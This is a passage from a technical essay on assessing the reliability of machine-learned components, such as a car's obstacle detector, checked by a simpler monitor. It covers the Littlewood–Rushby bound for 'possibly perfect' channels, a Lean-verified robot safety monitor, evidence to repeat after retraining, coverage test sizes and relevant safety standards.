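Popov and Strigini showed why engineers can't multiply the failure probabilities of a component and its checker. Littlewood and Rushby found a product that engineers can use, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). They consider two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and probably contains faults, while channel B is so simple that it may contain none. For a randomly chosen demand, such as an obstacle for which the car must brake,

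P(both channels fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

Here p_A is the probability that A fails on the demand, and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. If the detector misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the monitor is perfect with 99 per cent probability, the car fails on at most one obstacle in 100,000.

The product is valid because whether B is perfect is fixed by its design and doesn't change from one obstacle to the next. Learning that B is imperfect therefore reveals nothing about whether a particular obstacle is hard for A, whereas learning that B failed on that obstacle would suggest that the obstacle is difficult. The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

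In practice, assessors know neither probability exactly, and one misunderstanding could spoil both estimates. For instance, both teams may have worked from the same incomplete list of obstacles. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for this case and assume that both channels then always fail. If the remaining doubts about the two channels are independent, the limit becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

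P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates for the other cases. With the same numbers as before and a C of one in 10,000, the limit rises from 1 to 11 failures in 100,000 obstacles. Almost all of that limit comes from the possible misunderstanding, so a better detector would hardly lower it.

The formula is especially useful for a component that changes often, because retraining the detector changes p_A but not p_B. The fall in coverage that Terrosi and colleagues measured therefore can't invalidate the limit. Engineers only have to re-estimate p_A and check that the car still meets only the kinds of demand for which they assessed the monitor.

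Most monitors don't qualify, however. If engineers know that a lidar monitor overlooks low obstacles, p_B is 1 and the formula gives the monitor no credit. They can narrow the claim to obstacles that are tall enough for guaranteed detection. Suppose these account for 95 per cent of the detector's misses. The limit is then

0.001 × (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05) = 0.00006

or about 6 failures in 100,000 obstacles. But retraining can change the figure of 95 per cent, so the original difficulty returns. This is another reason to train the detector on low obstacles, because fewer of its misses would then fall outside the monitor's guarantee.

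The formula also covers only missed hazards. The monitor can raise a false alarm even when the detector works correctly, so the risk of a false alarm is not reduced by multiplying it by a second probability. Engineers need separate evidence about false alarms.

### Does a machine-checked monitor qualify?

Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, built a monitor for robots that share a workspace with people. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which engineers can write a program and have a computer check proofs about it. The monitor receives the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present and whether there is an emergency signal. It compares the measurements with fixed thresholds and chooses one of four actions:

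| Assessed risk | Action |
|---|---|
| Safe | Continue |
| Warning | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop |

The proofs cover the program that runs, not a separate model of it. They establish three main properties for all thresholds and all inputs:

- The monitor only chooses actions that its safety policy permits for the assessed risk.
- The robot continues without restriction only if the assessed risk is "safe".
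- No permitted action would be less restrictive than the chosen one.

These proofs justify a very low probability of error in the decision logic, but p_B in Littlewood and Rushby's formula refers to the whole protective channel. Rashid leaves sensor data acquisition and the choice of thresholds outside the proofs. The theorems hold for all thresholds, including a stopping distance far too short for the robot. If a sensor misses a person, the monitor receives the input "absent" and can let the robot continue at full speed without violating any theorem. Rashid ran the monitor on seven example situations, without a physical robot or live sensors.

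An assessor could add up the probabilities that a fault remains in each part of the channel. If these are 0.01 per cent for the logic, 2 per cent for the thresholds and 5 per cent for the processing of sensor data, the probability that the channel is imperfect is at most 7.01 per cent. Without the proofs, the logic might have contributed 1 per cent, so the proofs reduce the total only from 8 per cent to about 7. To reduce it much further, engineers would have to derive the thresholds from the robot's stopping distance and show that the sensors detect every person within that distance.

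LeanSafeHRC's decision logic therefore qualifies for this treatment, but the monitor as a whole does not yet. The same applies to any monitor in which a small verified program takes its input from a complicated sensor. Sha's sorting check comes closest to the ideal, because the list it examines is its complete input and "sorted" has an undisputed meaning.

### What to repeat after retraining

How much evidence survives an update depends on what each result assumes:

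| Evidence | After retraining the component | After changing only the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate of the component alone | Repeat | Keep |
| Monitor coverage | Repeat with the new component's hazards | Repeat |
| False alarms | Repeat | Repeat |
| Errors of both parts in the same situation | Repeat | Repeat |
| Running times with both parts active | Repeat | Repeat |
| Proof about the component | Repeat | Keep if the monitor still checks the same assumptions |
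| Proof about the monitor | Keep if it holds for any component | Repeat |
| Tests of the brakes | Keep if speeds and conditions stay the same | Keep if the monitor triggers the brakes in the same way |

If the monitor reads the component's internal values, engineers who retrain the component also have to rebuild the monitor before they repeat these tests. With an external monitor, they can skip the rebuild and reuse more of the old evidence.

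Changes smaller than retraining can also alter the errors. Paterson and colleagues describe a road-sign detector that engineers convert to a lighter format to run on the car's computer. The conversion stores the network's weights less precisely, so the engineers have to repeat the verification on that computer. The National Academies warn that small changes to data, parameters or surroundings can have very large effects on how the whole system behaves.

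Sometimes the hazard analysis needs revision even when nobody has changed the software. In trials of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, users encountered a hazard the designers had not foreseen. The system correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. According to Paterson and colleagues, this led the developers to re-examine the original hazard analysis. A car maker might likewise discover that drivers behave differently once they are used to the monitor.

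### How many hazards a new test needs

Measuring coverage again is usually the most expensive step. The requirement of about 3,000 hazards without a miss, for 99.9 per cent coverage at 95 per cent confidence, follows from (1 − m)ⁿ, the probability that a monitor with miss rate m catches n independent hazards in a row. If the monitor misses some hazards, the test has to be larger:

| Misses in the test | Hazards needed for 90% coverage | For 99% | For 99.9% |
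|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 6,294 |

The engineers must choose the size of the test in advance. If they keep adding hazards until the result is good enough, the confidence is lower than the table implies.

A monitor that only just meets the requirement, with a true coverage of exactly 99.9 per cent, has a 5 per cent chance of catching all 3,000 hazards and passing the test. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it can miss no more than about one hazard in 28,500. The team therefore needs either a monitor with a miss rate nearly thirty times lower than the requirement allows or a larger test that tolerates some misses.

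The hazards must also be independent and come from the current version of the component. Three thousand images of one cyclist count as a single hazard. SMIRK's verification data contain 208,884 images, but these come from fewer than 2,000 scenarios, with three human figures and two shapes. The scenarios vary speed, angle and distance in regular steps on the same kind of road, so even the number of scenarios overstates the variety.

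A team that retrains its detector every month would need about 36,000 new hazards a year for the zero-miss test. Replaying old hazards would take less effort, but some of them no longer occur with the new detector, and the replay includes none of the hazards the new detector has introduced. Old hazards are still useful for a quick check that can reject a bad version before the full test.

Testing more versions also increases the chance that one passes by luck. Suppose a team tests 20 versions, each with new hazards, and the monitor's true coverage is 99.9 per cent for all of them. If each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The safety case should therefore report the failed versions too, and the team should confirm the chosen version with new hazards.

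### Standards and the research agenda

Safety standards let engineers count a monitor towards a system's safety only under certain conditions. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), the main standard for faults in road-vehicle electronics, lets engineers divide a strict safety requirement between two elements with lower ratings if the elements are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to support the claim of independence with an analysis of failures that could affect both elements. They also have to analyse the impact of each change before they make it.

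DO-178C, the 2011 standard for aircraft software, has a similar rule. Monitored software may receive a less demanding rating if the monitor has the rating appropriate to the hazard, detects the relevant failures and can't be disabled by whatever caused the failure. This is attractive for a learned component because the strictest requirements then apply to the monitor, which is simpler. But joint training or a shared encoder could make both parts fail together, so the team would have to show that it doesn't.

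Neither standard was written for the errors a neural network makes when it works as its developers built it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses such errors in road vehicles and, as Burton explains, requires numerical acceptance criteria. ISO/PAS 8800 followed in 2024 with guidance specific to AI, including safety arguments and measures during operation. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than an international standard.

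EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance for European aviation, covers models that developers freeze before approval and excludes those that continue to learn in flight. A retrained network would therefore count as a new version that needs evidence. The paper also accepts monitoring and a conventional backup as ways to reduce the risk that remains when developers can't fully assure the learned part.

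In their 2020 report on autonomous road vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues advise engineers to use experimental data where possible to estimate how failures are related, and not to assume that they are independent. They also call for machine-learning and verification researchers to work together on networks that are easier to verify, which is close to co-design. The fourth chapter of the National Academies' 2025 report lists ten research gaps, on subjects such as data, uncertainty, verification and evaluation throughout a system's life, but none concerns developing a component and its monitor together.
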